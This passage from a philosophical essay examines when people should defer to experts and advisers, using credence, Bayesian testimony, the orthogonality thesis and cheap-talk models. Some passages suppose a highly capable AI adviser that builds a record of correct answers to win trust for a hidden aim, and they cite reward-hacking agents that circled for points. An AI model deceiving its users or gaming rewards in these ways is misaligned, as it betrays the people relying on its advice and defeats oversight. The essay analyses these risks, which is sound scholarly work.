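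The proof of the other half is much longer. It relies on total trust covering every kind of quantity, including the payoffs of complicated gambles. Kevin Dorst had earlier conjectured that it was enough to trust the expert about every *claim*, including claims conditional on other claims. Two of his co-authors, Brooke Husic and Branden Fitelson, found a counterexample by computer. It has three possibilities, and the expert has different opinions in each, so the listener doesn't know which opinions the expert holds.

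| | Listener | Expert, if the first is true | Expert, if the second is true | Expert, if the third is true | Payoff of the bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First possibility | 17% | 45% | 15% | 30% | +29 |
| Second possibility | 56% | 10% | 70% | 10% | −3 |
| Third possibility | 27% | 45% | 15% | 60% | −13 |
| Expected payoff | −0.26 | +6.9 | +0.3 | +0.6 | |

The listener trusts the expert about every claim, and the expert would take the bet whichever opinions it held. But she expects to lose on the bet, and she learns nothing from the expert's acceptance because she could have predicted it. So even someone who trusts an adviser on every yes-or-no question may have good reason not to let it decide for them.

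We can also tell from the expert's possible opinions whether the expert deserves total trust. Each possible opinion must be an average of what the expert would think if it knew that it was the expert and the other opinions it thinks the expert might hold. Ahmed's 70% passes because it is halfway between 100% and Brown's 40%. The anti-expert's 20% fails because no average of 100% and 80% is 20%. The listener's own opinion must also be an average of the opinions she thinks the expert might hold. If a patient is 90% sure that Ahmed is better, but knows that the better doctor would give this at most 70%, she doesn't totally trust the better doctor.

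### Trust and expected accuracy

Dorst and colleagues show that someone totally trusts an expert about a quantity if and only if she expects the expert's estimate to be at least as accurate as her own on *every* reasonable way of measuring accuracy. So we are right to think that we let experts decide because we expect them to be more accurate, if "more accurate" has this demanding sense. *A global accuracy characterisation of trust* (Molinari 2023) gives a simpler, direct proof for the accuracy of a person's opinions as a whole.

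A measure is reasonable in this sense if it gives people no incentive to exaggerate. Someone who is 70% confident of rain minimizes her expected penalty by answering 70% if the penalty is the square of the distance between her answer and the truth (1 for rain, 0 for no rain). If the penalty were the distance itself, she would do best to exaggerate and answer 100%.

The word "every" matters. An example in the paper, credited there to Richard Pettigrew, shows that an expert can do better on the squared measure for every quantity and still not deserve total trust. In a simplified version, the owner of a bridge thinks there is a 20% chance of a serious fault. An inspector says "100%" if there is a fault and "40%" if there isn't. The inspector's expected squared error is 0.8 × 0.4² = 0.128, and the owner's is 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16, so the inspector is more accurate on this measure.

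Now suppose a repair costs £30,000, and a fault that nobody repairs costs £100,000. The inspector's probabilities always favour a repair, since even a 40% risk is worth £40,000. If the owner delegates, he pays £30,000 for certain. If he goes by his own 20%, he skips the repair and expects to lose £20,000. He shouldn't hand over this decision, although the inspector has the better average score. (It would be better still to hear the inspector's number first and repair only if it is 100%, which has an expected cost of £6,000.)

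A track record such as an average score can hide the problem in the bridge example, where the inspector's errors are all in the same direction and happen to cross the point at which the decision changes. The owner can discover this only by comparing each of the inspector's numbers with the truth.

All this is from the listener's point of view. Total trust is a relation between her credences and what she thinks the expert's credences might be, so she can totally trust a charlatan if she is wrong about him. She can use the theorem to work out what follows if she expects the expert to be more accurate, but she needs other evidence that the expert is more accurate.

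### Improving on a better forecaster

*Local Trust*, an informal post about the theory on the forum LessWrong, gives an example of a listener who can improve on an expert she totally trusts. The expert, Alice, forecasts rain and only ever gives one of four numbers. The table converts the post's fractions into what the listener would expect over 60 days.

| Alice's forecast | Number of days | Days with rain | Share with rain |
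|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| 75% | 20 | 14 | 70% |
| 25% | 24 | 6 | 25% |
| 0% | 12 | 0 | 0% |
| Total | 60 | 24 | 40% |

Before she hears from Alice, the listener's credence in rain is 40%. If she learns only that Alice's forecast is at least 75%, her credence becomes 75%, because 18 of the 24 days with such forecasts are wet. If she learns only that the forecast is at least 25%, her credence becomes 24/48, or 50%. If she learns only that it is at most 25%, her credence becomes 6/36, or about 17%. Each result is on the right side of the threshold, so she totally trusts Alice about rain. But if she learns that the forecast is *exactly* 75%, her credence should be 70%, because she knows Alice is a little overconfident at that point.

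She should still prefer Alice's judgment to her own 40%. Consider a daily bet that wins £28 if it rains and loses £72 if it doesn't, which is worth taking only if rain is more than 72% likely. Over the 60 days she could follow one of three policies:

- On her own 40%, she never bets, and makes nothing.
- If she lets Alice decide, she bets whenever the forecast is 75% or 100%. It rains on 18 of those 24 days, and she makes 18 × £28 − 6 × £72 = £72.
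- If she hears each forecast and corrects it, she bets only when it is 100%, and makes 4 × £28 = £112.

Other stakes would change the size of the gains, but letting Alice decide a bet on rain never does worse on average than the listener relying on her own 40% estimate. This is true only by a narrow margin, because if it rained on fewer than 14 of the 20 days with a 75% forecast, the listener would do better on some bets by deciding for herself.

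The listener here adds knowledge of how Alice's numbers relate to rain, not a second opinion about the weather. A reader of the post asked whether this makes her more of an expert than Alice on Alice's calibration, and the reply was that it does, since Alice is only an expert on rain. The reply also gives a more extreme case. Suppose the listener is 50-50 about rain and knows that Alice says 60% whenever it is going to rain and 40% whenever it isn't. On hearing 60%, the listener should be certain of rain. She would rather bet on Alice's numbers than on her own 50%, even though she thinks Alice is hugely underconfident.

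This bears on the dispute about preemption. If the listener satisfied Reflection, nothing else she knew would matter once she had Alice's forecast, and she could do no better than copy it. If she only totally trusts Alice, she may be able to improve on the forecast by correcting it, even when Alice is better in every respect that matters for the bet. Preemption arguably allows this correction, which uses evidence about the forecaster and not about the weather, but the listener still has to use her own judgment after hearing the forecast. She needs to know how often it rains when Alice says 75%, and for a new kind of question, such as the one about the gene, she would have no past forecasts from which to work out a similar correction.

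Alice's case depends on the trust being *local*, meaning that it covers only bets on rain. If an expert has no doubts about its own status, total trust on all subjects is equivalent to Reflection. A bet with the same stakes as before, but called off unless Alice says exactly 75%, shows why. Alice would take it and the listener would expect to lose on it, so the listener doesn't trust Alice with bets about her own forecasts. Most real deference is local, and its theory is less complete. The link with expected accuracy holds for a single quantity, but Dorst and colleagues only conjecture that total trust about a question always makes it sensible to delegate every decision that depends on it.

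### Whose payoffs the adviser uses

In the theorem, the expert contributes only its probabilities. The payoffs are those of the person deferring, because Dorst and colleagues define the value of each option as its utility to her. The option the expert "recommends" is therefore the one that is best given her payoffs and the expert's probabilities. The theorem uses the probabilities the expert actually has, so to apply it to a conversation, we have to assume that the expert reports them truthfully.

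A real adviser usually works out its recommendation on its own, and may have different payoffs in mind from those of the person it advises. Suppose a violinist has a painful hand. Her surgeon thinks an operation would cure the pain, but has a 25% chance of leaving one finger slightly stiff. The violinist fully accepts this figure. Not operating is worth 0 to both of them, and they value the results of operating as follows.

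| | No stiffness (75%) | Stiff finger (25%) | Expected value of operating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon's payoffs | +10 | −10 | +5 |
| Violinist's payoffs | +10 | −100 | −17.5 |

The surgeon recommends the operation, which would be good advice for most patients, but the violinist should refuse because a stiff finger would end her career. They agree on the medical facts, and the surgeon is honest and careful. On his payoffs, the operation is worthwhile if the risk of stiffness is below 50%, but on hers the risk has to be below one in eleven, or about 9%.

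She would therefore learn much more from the surgeon's probability than from his recommendation. "You should have the operation" tells her at most that he puts the risk below 50%. If he tells her that it is 25%, she can combine this with her own payoffs and get the right answer. Of course, a surgeon who was keen to operate could say 5%, and she would then agree to it. (A later section deals with advisers that have a motive to mislead.)

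Meacham describes the same difference between belief and action in *Deference and Uniqueness*. If Jane is perfectly rational and her evidence is at least as good as yours, it seems rational for you to believe what she believes. But what she may rationally do also depends on her desires and options, so you can't simply copy her actions. Even if you share her beliefs, desires and options, you might not be rationally required to do what she does. If two people in the same situation have to bet on a fair coin at even odds, one may rationally choose heads and the other tails.

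More knowledge would help the surgeon and the violinist, because they rank the outcomes in the same order. If the surgeon could predict exactly which operations would cause stiffness, he would recommend only the others, and she would agree every time. But when the rankings are opposed, more knowledge doesn't help and can make the advice worse. Suppose the system in the gene case scores actions only by how many future deaths they prevent, while the person who asked wants humanity to continue. As the system becomes more certain that the gene would sterilise everyone, it recommends the gene more strongly, and the person has more reason to refuse.

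Trusting an adviser's beliefs, even its beliefs about what is good for the person it advises, is not the same as trusting its recommendations. A vastly superior adviser might know what she wants, perhaps better than she does, and total trust can cover its estimates of how well each option would turn out for her. She could then rely on its recommendation if it had chosen the option with the highest such estimate. But an adviser can know her payoffs perfectly and still choose according to different ones, as the surgeon would if he knew exactly what a stiff finger meant to a violinist and kept to his usual scale.

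## Advice that seems plainly false

Zagzebski imagines a doctor with an excellent record who tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour for the rest of his life. Almost anyone would refuse. But the patient knows much less medicine than the doctor and would usually do well to defer to her. To justify refusing, he needs a reason that holds even though she is the better judge, and it isn't obvious that "this is absurd" is one.

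### What makes a judgment outrageous

Grundmann calls a judgment *outrageous* for a person at a given time if that person has a strong impression at that time that it is false. An outrageous judgment can therefore be true, and the person may have no good reason to doubt it.

He arrives at this definition after rejecting stricter ones. An outrageous judgment needn't be far from the hearer's own view, since "2 + 2 = 5" is outrageous but off by only one. A better suggestion is that a judgment is outrageous when the hearer is highly confident that it is false. Suppose five friends split a €242 bill, and Paul, who is good at mental arithmetic, says each owes €450. Another friend has worked out roughly €48 in her head. She may not be sure of her own figure, but she is very sure that the correct share isn't €450.

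But advice can still seem false to someone who is no longer confident that it is. In another of Grundmann's examples, a student in his first logic course thinks that an argument is clearly invalid. His instructor tells him that it is valid and hurries off without explaining. He ought to believe her. If he does, he is no longer confident that she is wrong, but the argument still looks invalid to him. Similarly, someone who has measured the two lines in an optical illusion and knows that they are equal may still see one as longer.

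This is why Grundmann treats outrageousness as a fact about the hearer's psychology and not about the evidence. Outrageousness also varies from person to person. The claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism may be outrageous to medical scientists but not to people who oppose vaccination.

### Whether preemption leaves room to refuse

Preemption is the view that an authority's judgment replaces a layperson's own reasons. Lackey objects that this leaves the layperson no way to reject an outrageous claim. In her example, a churchgoer regards her pastor as an authority on morality, and he tells her that women are morally inferior to men. She has a great deal of evidence against this, but under preemption she may not use it, so it becomes rational for her to believe him. Lackey adds that, under preemption, the claim shouldn't even strike the churchgoer as absurd, because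 it is absurd only in light of the evidence she has set aside.

Grundmann has a good answer to the point about how the claim seems to the person receiving the advice, but the main objection is harder to answer. Preemption makes her own reasons unusable but doesn't remove them from her mind, so they can still make the claim seem false, as in an illusion.

Zagzebski replies that people can stop treating someone as an authority. The patient presumably trusts his belief that he shouldn't take so many pills more than his belief that this doctor is a good guide to his health. He can give up the belief about the doctor, and her advice then no longer replaces his own reasons. Lackey objects that many people still regard a pastor like this one as an authority, and Zagzebski's view implies that they are rational to believe him. And if the patient checks each piece of advice against what he already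 knows, and drops the doctor when the conflict is bad enough, he seems to be weighing her advice after all.

Grundmann defends preemption but thinks that Zagzebski's reply fails. The patient's reasons for finding the prescription absurd come from the little he knows about medicine, and the doctor's judgment has already replaced those reasons. A replaced reason has no weight, so it can't outweigh the judgment that replaced it. Grundmann compares this to the worker whose colleague says that a red lamp is shining on the widgets. However red the widgets look, looking at them again won't help the worker. He needs evidence from elsewhere, such as someone else's word that the colleague was lying.

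The comparison with the lamp seems weak. The widgets would look red whether or not the colleague was telling the truth, so their colour is no evidence about her honesty. But an absurd prescription is evidence that the doctor misspoke or misread her notes, because such slips can easily produce an absurd number and her careful thought almost never does. The patient can therefore suspect that he hasn't heard her considered judgment, which is the only thing that could properly replace his own reasons. Grundmann considers this suggestion and insists that the patient needs some independent sign of a slip, but he supports this with the same comparison.

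### Reasons from outside the expert's field

Grundmann's own solution is that preemption covers only reasons that belong to the expert's field. He thinks laypeople usually have three other kinds of evidence:

- social evidence, about what other people think, especially other experts;
- analytic evidence, about logic and the meanings of words;
- evidence from other disciplines.

He applies these to eight outrageous claims.

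| Claim | Reason to reject it | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A doctor prescribes 4,000 pills an hour for life | The patient would have heard of such prescriptions if doctors gave them | Social |
| A calculator shows 2 + 2 = 5 | Schools and textbooks agree that the answer is 4 | Social |
| A forecaster predicts that it will rain potatoes | Potatoes grow underground, so a storm is very unlikely to pick them up | Other discipline (physics) |
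| Paul says that each of five friends owes €450 of a €242 bill | A part can't be larger than the whole | Analytic |
| A pastor says that women are morally inferior to men | Most moral experts disagree | Social |
| An AI researcher says that knowledge has turned out false | Nothing false counts as knowledge | Analytic |
| A philosopher says that there are no numbers | Most philosophers disagree | Social |
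| A biologist's theory contains an obvious contradiction | A contradiction can't be true | Analytic |

Sometimes preemption doesn't apply. A calculator is better than people at hard sums, but perhaps not at 2 + 2. And if a philosopher says there are no experts, nobody can believe this on her authority, because if it were true, she would have no authority.

The boundary of a field is hard to draw, however. Paul's field is arithmetic, and the rule that a share can't exceed the total looks like part of arithmetic. A good meteorologist probably also knows more physics than her audience. Grundmann answers that laypeople can still rely on what physicists think about raining potatoes, but that is social evidence again. If an adviser is better than people at every discipline, including logic, social evidence may be the only kind left, and everyone they could ask would be a layperson compared with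 the adviser.

Laypeople can still outweigh an expert if enough of them independently reach the same answer. Grundmann's example is an expert who gets 90% of calculations right, against 1,000 laypeople who are each right slightly more than half the time. On a yes-or-no question, even 55 laypeople who are each right 51% of the time would be enough. If they all agree, the odds that they are right are (51/49)^55, or just over 9 to 1, compared with 9 to 1 for the expert. But this only works if they don't all make the same mistake for the same reason. Most people get the Monty Hall puzzle wrong because they share the same intuition, so a thousand of them would outvote a mathematician who was right.

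### When there is nobody else to ask

By Grundmann's count, a layperson can reject the claim in six of the eight cases without using reasons from the expert's field. The other two, the pills and the pastor, are exceptions only if the layperson lives in a community with no access to outside information. Such a person has no social evidence, so Grundmann concludes that it would be rational for them to accept the claim even though it is probably false. He thinks rational people sometimes end up with false beliefs.

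The count depends on which examples he isolates. Someone who had never heard of any philosopher except the one who denies that there are numbers would also lose the table's reason for rejecting that claim. So we shouldn't read "six out of eight" as an estimate of how often laypeople can protect themselves.

The isolated patient also has more to go on than Grundmann allows. At 4,000 an hour, he would take 96,000 pills a day. If each weighs half a gram, that is 48 kilograms, and he can know without any medical training that he can't swallow that much. Zagzebski chose 4,000 rather than 40,000 so that the prescription would be absurd but physically possible. Even 4,000 seems too many for that.

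We can fix the example by lowering the dose to 40 pills an hour. The patient may remember that this doctor has never prescribed more than six pills a day to him or anyone he knows, which suggests that she made a mistake. He may use this evidence even under preemption, because it is about her and not about medicine. He should ask her whether she meant it. If she repeats the number and explains that the pills are tiny and his body can't store what they contain, a mistake becomes much less likely, and Grundmann's view that he should believe her is easier to accept.

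Grundmann considers whether the patient should at least want a second doctor's opinion, since his life may be at stake. He replies that the same reason would apply to any serious treatment, whether or not it seemed absurd. He is right that a mistake could be as harmful either way, but a mistake is more likely when the dose is absurd.

The woman who hears the pastor has a different reason to hesitate. In a footnote, Grundmann accepts that if a layperson has only weak evidence that someone is an expert, the expert's word only partly disables her own reasons. In that case, he accepts that she may be able to reject a claim simply because it is outrageous. People can rarely check a pastor's moral judgments as they would check a weather forecast, so her evidence that he is an expert is probably weak. She also has no reason to think that he has considered everything she knows about herself and other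 women. On Grundmann's conditions, it seems she needn't believe the pastor.

This won't help everyone in her position. Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, points out that a thoroughly corrupt society may have no authorities who disagree, and the ones people trust may make no logical mistakes and contradict no other discipline. Even if the pastor isn't really an authority, because he doesn't know more about morality than she does, that helps her only if she can find it out.

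### True claims that seem false

Grundmann is reluctant to let people reject a claim just because it seems outrageous, since many such claims are true. According to the theory of relativity, two distant events can be simultaneous for one observer and not for another moving past, and neither observer is mistaken. He imagines a pupil, Sara, learning this from her teacher. Everything in her experience suggests that two events either happen at the same time or don't, but she should believe the physicists.

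Some claims that seem false are easy to check. Suppose a rope fits tightly around the equator, and someone makes it 12 metres longer and raises it to the same height all the way around. It would be 1.9 metres off the ground, though people tend to guess almost zero. Adding 12 metres to the circumference of any circle adds 12/(2π) metres to its radius, however large the circle is. Someone who remembers this formula from school can confirm the answer without trusting anybody. She can also test the answer to the Monty Hall problem by playing the game with three cards, but she has to rely on physicists for relativity because she can't test it at home.

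Grundmann thinks the feeling of outrageousness is often useful because it helps people notice very irrational claims. But experts often discover things that conflict with laypeople's beliefs and are hard for them to take in, so the feeling is biased against experts. This is plausible, but we can't tell from his examples how large the bias is. They are all claims that experts went on to confirm, and there is no similar list of absurd doses that a pharmacist quietly corrected.

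Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), distinguishes *clear* mistakes from *great* ones. Suppose someone adds about thirty numbers, exactly one of which has a decimal fraction. If the total is a whole number, it is clearly wrong, though perhaps by less than one. Another total might be wrong by thousands, and nobody could tell without redoing the sum. If people had to look for great mistakes, they would have to redo the authority's work, and there would be little point in having an authority. Looking only for clear mistakes takes almost no effort. Raz thinks authorities could still do their job if clearly mistaken orders were not binding, though he doesn't commit himself to the view that they aren't.

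Paul's €450 is a clear and large mistake, while "2 + 2 = 5" is clear but small. A doctor who prescribes 50 milligrams of a drug her patient doesn't know, when she means 5, might kill him, and the prescription would look normal to him. People who reject only what seems outrageous will miss mistakes like this, and they will miss more of them the further an adviser's reasoning is beyond their own.

Correct advice can also seem plainly wrong. Someone who hears the right answer to the Monty Hall puzzle may think, "There are two doors left, so the chances must be equal." This feels as simple as the check on the decimal fraction. She can test her reasoning by applying it to a question whose answer she knows. A lottery ticket either wins or loses, but those outcomes aren't equally likely.

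### Hume and Price on improbable reports

In 1748 the philosopher David Hume published "Of Miracles", an essay on whether testimony could ever make it reasonable to believe in a miracle, which he defined as a violation of a law of nature. As John Earman explains in *Hume's Abject Failure* (2000), Hume thought that if something has always happened in our experience, we have a full "proof" that it is a law, and so a full proof against any report of an exception.

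If "proof" means certainty, this goes too far, because no evidence could then persuade anyone that they were wrong about a law. Earman gives the example of physicists who look for decaying protons. They have observed an enormous number of protons and never seen one decay, but they still spend money on the search, which would make no sense if they were certain of the result. Hume himself discusses an Indian prince who had never been anywhere cold and didn't believe the first reports of frost. Hume thinks the prince was right to demand very strong testimony. But that demand makes sense only if such testimony could change the prince's mind, so he can't have started out certain. Hume also writes of weighing one proof against another, so perhaps he only meant that miracles are extremely improbable.

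Richard Price, a minister who had arranged the posthumous publication of Thomas Bayes's essay on probability, replied to Hume in 1767. In *The True Title of Bayes's Essay* (2013), Stephen Stigler calls the reply a direct probabilistic challenge to Hume. Price argued that past experience never gives certainty about the future. Even if a solid has landed on the same face a million times in a row, he wrote, it is only probable that it will do so again. Earman puts the probability at 1,000,001/1,000,002, using a rule that follows from Bayes's assumptions but that neither Bayes nor Price derived.

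Price also argued that people rightly believe very improbable things on ordinary testimony. When a newspaper prints the winning number in a lottery, readers believe it, although the odds against that number were perhaps a million to one and newspapers misprint numbers much more often than that. If readers believed a report only when the event was more likely than a misprint, they would have to disbelieve every lottery result. Hume wrote to Price that his argument was "new and plausible and ingenious, and perhaps solid".

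The lottery shows that we can't simply compare those two improbabilities. What we need is Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use with odds:

odds after hearing the claim = odds before × (chance that the adviser would say it if it were true ÷ chance that the adviser would say it if it were false)

The adviser's reliability matters only through the two chances in the brackets, and the same reliability can go with very different values for them.

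### One adviser, three answers

Suppose a lottery has a million tickets, one of which wins, and an adviser answers 99.9% of questions about the lottery correctly. The adviser says that ticket 482,913 won, which had a one in a million chance of happening. How much we should believe this depends on how the adviser came to say so.

Suppose we ask whether ticket 482,913 won a lottery in which each ticket has a one-in-a-million chance, and the adviser says yes. The adviser had a 99.9% chance of saying yes if the ticket won and a 0.1% chance if it lost. The answer therefore multiplies the odds of a win by 999, from one in a million to about one in a thousand, so the ticket almost certainly lost.

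Now suppose we asked, "Which ticket won?" and the adviser named this one. The adviser still makes a mistake once in a thousand times, but we assume its mistakes are spread evenly over the 999,999 losing tickets, so the chance that it would name this ticket by mistake is about one in a billion. Its answer multiplies the odds that this ticket won by about a billion, which raises the probability to 99.9%. This is why Price's readers can trust their newspaper.

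Finally, suppose we ask the same question, but there is one chance in a thousand that the adviser wants us to believe ticket 482,913 won and would name it whether or not it won. The chance that the adviser would name the ticket if it had lost rises from one in a billion to about one in a thousand. The probability that the ticket won falls back to 0.1%.

Over a billion draws, ticket 482,913 would win about 1,000 times, and the results would be roughly as follows.

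| How the adviser came to name the ticket | Named, and it won | Named, but it lost | Chance that it won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no question | 999 | 1,000,000 | 0.1% |
| Open question, mistakes spread evenly | 999 | 1 | 99.9% |
| Open question, possible motive | 999 | 1,000,000 | 0.1% |

For the ticket to be more likely than not to have won, the chance of the motive would have to be below about one in a million. Checking the adviser's answers about other tickets wouldn't help to rule the motive out, because its mistakes there would be no more frequent than before. (The next section discusses what evidence about motives people can get.)

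Pierre-Simon Laplace gave calculations like these in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814), using a witness who tells the truth nine times in ten. If the witness says that number 79 was drawn from an urn of 1,000 numbers, the probability that it was is 90%. That probability drops to 7.5% if the witness has bet on 79 and would name it in one of every nine lies. If the urn instead holds 999 black balls and one white one, and the witness says that the white one was drawn, the probability that it was is under 1%, because a witness who lies about a black ball can only say "white".

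The most important factor is therefore how likely the adviser would be to say this particular thing if it were false. We can't learn this from an overall accuracy rate, which counts all mistakes alike. If one lottery ticket in a million wins, an adviser that always answered "no" when asked whether a particular ticket had won would be right 999,999 times in a million, but nobody would learn anything from its answers.

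### What else could explain the answer

Bayes' rule helps explain why the outrageous claims deserve different treatment. A weather forecaster might mistakenly predict a dry day, but she wouldn't mistakenly predict a shower of potatoes, so we can almost rule out an ordinary forecasting error. She might be joking, or someone might have tampered with her script. Both are rare, but much more likely than a shower of potatoes. Similarly, Paul could have misread the bill as €2,250, which would give exactly €450 each, and someone who sees "5" on a calculator may have pressed 3 instead of one of the 2s.

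The logic student should believe his instructor because his impression that the argument is invalid isn't very good evidence. Suppose that 5% of the arguments that look clearly invalid to him are valid, and that the instructor is right 99% of the time about such arguments. The odds that this one is valid start at 1 to 19, and her saying that it is valid multiplies them by 99, which gives a probability of about 84%. If only one such argument in 10,000 were valid, he should think she had probably made a mistake. Grundmann is right that a feeling of falsehood doesn't tell us which of these situations we are in. We also need to know how often such feelings are wrong on that subject.

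A second adviser helps most when there are many ways to be wrong. Laplace imagines two witnesses, one truthful nine times in ten and the other seven, who both say number 2 came out of an urn. If the urn held only two numbers, the probability that they are right is 21/22, or about 95%. With a hundred numbers, the probability is 2079/2080, or about 99.95%, because two people who lied separately would rarely choose the same wrong number. This assumes the witnesses haven't agreed on their story. Two copies of the same AI system might well give the same wrong answer, so a second copy would add much less.

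Some advice seems implausible because it promises so much. The mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that even a tiny chance of an infinitely good life after death is worth more than anything people might give up for it. By the same reasoning, an adviser could get people to do almost anything by promising them enough. Laplace answers that a liar would also choose the largest promise. He treats the possible numbers of happy lives as numbers in an urn, each equally likely beforehand, and supposes that half the time a liar would announce the highest number. A promise of more lives is then less likely to be true, which nearly cancels out the larger benefit. If there was one chance in a thousand that the adviser would lie, even a promise of a billion lives is worth fewer than 2,000 on average. This result depends on the assumption that every number is equally likely, and someone who thought very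 large benefits more common could reach a different one. But it shows that a larger promise needn't be a stronger reason to act.

The answer in the gene case most resembles the open question about the lottery. So many sequences are possible that a random mistake would probably have produced one that did nothing. If the system's record applied to this question at all, the record would be good evidence that the sequence does what the system claims. It would be much weaker evidence that the system had no other reason to want this gene in people, because a system with such a reason could have given the same 1,000 correct answers first.

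## Why competence does not show good intent

In the lottery example, a one-in-a-thousand chance that the adviser wanted people to believe in a particular ticket made its answer almost worthless, however accurate it was otherwise. So it matters a lot whether very capable advisers tend to have good motives. Many people expect them to, reasoning that an adviser that understands everything else better than we do would presumably also understand why it shouldn't harm us.

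### Whether intelligence brings good goals

Bostrom argued in 2012 that we can't count on an intelligent agent having good goals. His *orthogonality thesis* is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. By intelligence he means the ability to achieve goals, whatever they are. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. Most people want money only for what it buys, so for them it isn't a final goal. His best-known example is a superintelligence that wants only to maximise the number of paperclips in the universe, and turns all matter, including people, into paperclips.

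So the system in the gene case could be as skilled as its record suggests whether it cares about people or only wants their trust. We can't infer from Bostrom's thesis how likely either possibility is.

Leonard Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024) answers two arguments against the thesis that a highly intelligent system could have bad goals. One holds that moral reasoning isn't a separate skill. Müller and Cannon note that people can ask whether their own goals are sensible. A system that reasons better than people about everything else should be able to do the same, and to see that turning the universe into paperclips isn't worthwhile. Peter Railton adds that psychopaths have cognitive deficits as well as moral ones. He suggests that people learn to respond to the moral and non-moral features of a situation together, and that each kind of learning depends on the other.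 If AI systems are similar, one that lacked moral sensitivity would probably be worse at other things too.

Dung also mentions the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists of the twentieth century supported Nazi Germany. Most outstanding researchers left Germany and Austria and spoke out against Hitler, unlike much of the population. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the regime dismissed Jewish academics in 1933, so many of those who left had little choice. Two Nobel laureates in physics, Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, were also committed Nazis.

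Dung accepts that a superintelligence might be better than anyone at moral reasoning. But he argues that the orthogonality thesis is about goals, and that a system could write the best ethics papers in the world without caring about their conclusions. It could reconsider its goals, but it would usually have no motive to change them. Dung compares such a system to a footballer who wants his team to win. If the footballer stopped wanting this, he might join the other side, and his team would be less likely to win. Wanting his team to win therefore gives him a reason to keep wanting it.

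But people sometimes change their final goals after thinking about them. Dung suggests that we could count only basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, as people's final goals, since people don't revise these. This seems too convenient, because it leaves out the goals that moral reflection changes. His better reply is that an AI system's goals may come from a part of its training that has nothing to do with how well it reasons. If so, we can learn little about whether it would revise its goals from the fact that people revise theirs.

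Dung has in mind *reinforcement learning*, in which developers specify a reward and train a system to get as much of it as possible. They can make a system excellent at earning almost any reward, including a pointless one. Some systems trained on video games learned to collect points by moving in circles forever instead of playing the game as intended. He leaves open whether every reward could also produce a system that handles a wide range of difficult tasks, and whether the argument covers systems trained in other ways. A system might also come to pursue something that only tended to accompany the reward during training. Its developers would then be unsure of its goals even if they had chosen the reward well.

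The other argument relies on *moral internalism*, the view that nobody can sincerely judge that they ought to do something without having some motivation to do it. Olle Häggström has pointed out that if this is true, and there are objective moral truths that a superintelligence would know, then it would be motivated to act morally. In a 2020 survey, about 65% of metaethics specialists accepted or leaned towards objective moral truths, and 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two views were independent, about 27% would hold both. Dung thinks that people who believe in objective moral truths are more likely to reject internalism, so the real share is probably lower.

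Dung replies that internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgment, not a prediction about what clever agents will do. Internalists usually accept that someone could be an excellent professor of ethics and feel no pull to behave well, but they would deny that this professor sincerely makes moral judgments. If a superintelligence told us that killing is wrong and then killed everyone, internalists would conclude that it hadn't sincerely judged killing to be wrong, though that conclusion wouldn't help us.

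Dung also notes that a person unmoved by morality might give excellent ethical advice. So a long run of wise answers to moral questions wouldn't show that an adviser cares about morality. An adviser that doesn't care could still be useful if it had no reason to mislead anyone.

Dung seems right that intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals. Railton's more modest claim, that intelligence and moral sensitivity normally develop together, could still be true. But the evidence for it comes from people, who also have similar emotions and grow up among other people. Either of these might explain the connection, so we can't infer from this evidence how strong the connection would be in an adviser with neither.

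### What a biased adviser can convey

An adviser may be unable to pass on most of what it knows even if it wants nearly the same thing as the person it advises. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much information gets through.

Suppose a town council has to decide how much to spend on a flood wall. (*Signaling Games* (2007) describes spending on a public project as a typical application of the model.) The right amount is somewhere between nothing and £1 million, and the council initially thinks every amount in that range is equally likely. An engineer knows the right amount exactly, but he wants the council to spend £50,000 more than that. The council knows this. He can say anything he likes without penalty, and the council can't check it. Economists call this *cheap talk*.

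Let *t* be the right amount and *a* the amount the council spends, both as shares of £1 million, and let *b* be the engineer's bias, here 0.05. The council's loss is (*a* − *t*)², and the engineer's loss is (*a* − *t* − *b*)².

The engineer can't get the council to believe an exact figure. If the council took his figures at face value, he would add £50,000 to each. If it then subtracted £50,000 from each figure, he would add £100,000.

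He can still convey something if he is vague. Suppose he says only "low", "medium" or "high", and the council spends the midpoint of the range that goes with each word. He has no reason to misuse the words if, when the right amount is exactly on the boundary between two ranges, he likes both midpoints equally. The amount he wants, which is *b* above the boundary, must then be halfway between them. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, simplifies this condition to

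next boundary = 2 × this boundary − previous boundary + 4*b*

So each range is wider than the one below it by 4*b*. If there are *N* ranges and the lowest has width *w*, the widths are *w*, *w* + 4*b*, *w* + 8*b* and so on. They have to add up to 1, which gives

*Nw* + 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* = 1

Since *w* must be positive, *N* ranges are possible only if 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is less than 1. With *b* = 0.05, this expression is 0.6 for three ranges and 1.2 for four, so the engineer can use at most three words. The lowest range is then (1 − 0.6)/3, or 2/15, wide, and the boundaries are at 2/15 and 7/15.

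| Engineer's word | Right amount | Council spends |
|---|---|---|
| Low | £0 to £133,000 | £67,000 |
| Medium | £133,000 to £467,000 | £300,000 |
| High | £467,000 to £1 million | £733,000 |

If the right amount is £133,000, for example, the engineer would like £183,000. That is about £117,000 more than the council spends when it hears "low" and about £117,000 less than it spends when it hears "medium", so he gains nothing by choosing one word over the other. The "high" range is the widest because he always wants more spending, so the council has most reason to discount that word.

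The more biased the engineer is, the fewer words he can use. He can use two words only if *b* is below 1/4. If he wants at least £250,000 more than the right amount, he would rather say "high" than "low" even when the council should spend nothing, so the council learns nothing from what he says. The table gives the council's typical error (the square root of its average squared error) when it makes the best use of the engineer's advice, and when it lets him decide instead.

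| Engineer's bias | Most words he can use | Typical error if the council uses his advice | Error if he decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| £10,000 | 7 | £57,000 | £10,000 |
| £50,000 | 3 | £126,000 | £50,000 |
| £200,000 | 2 | £247,000 | £200,000 |
| £300,000 | 1 | £289,000 | £300,000 |

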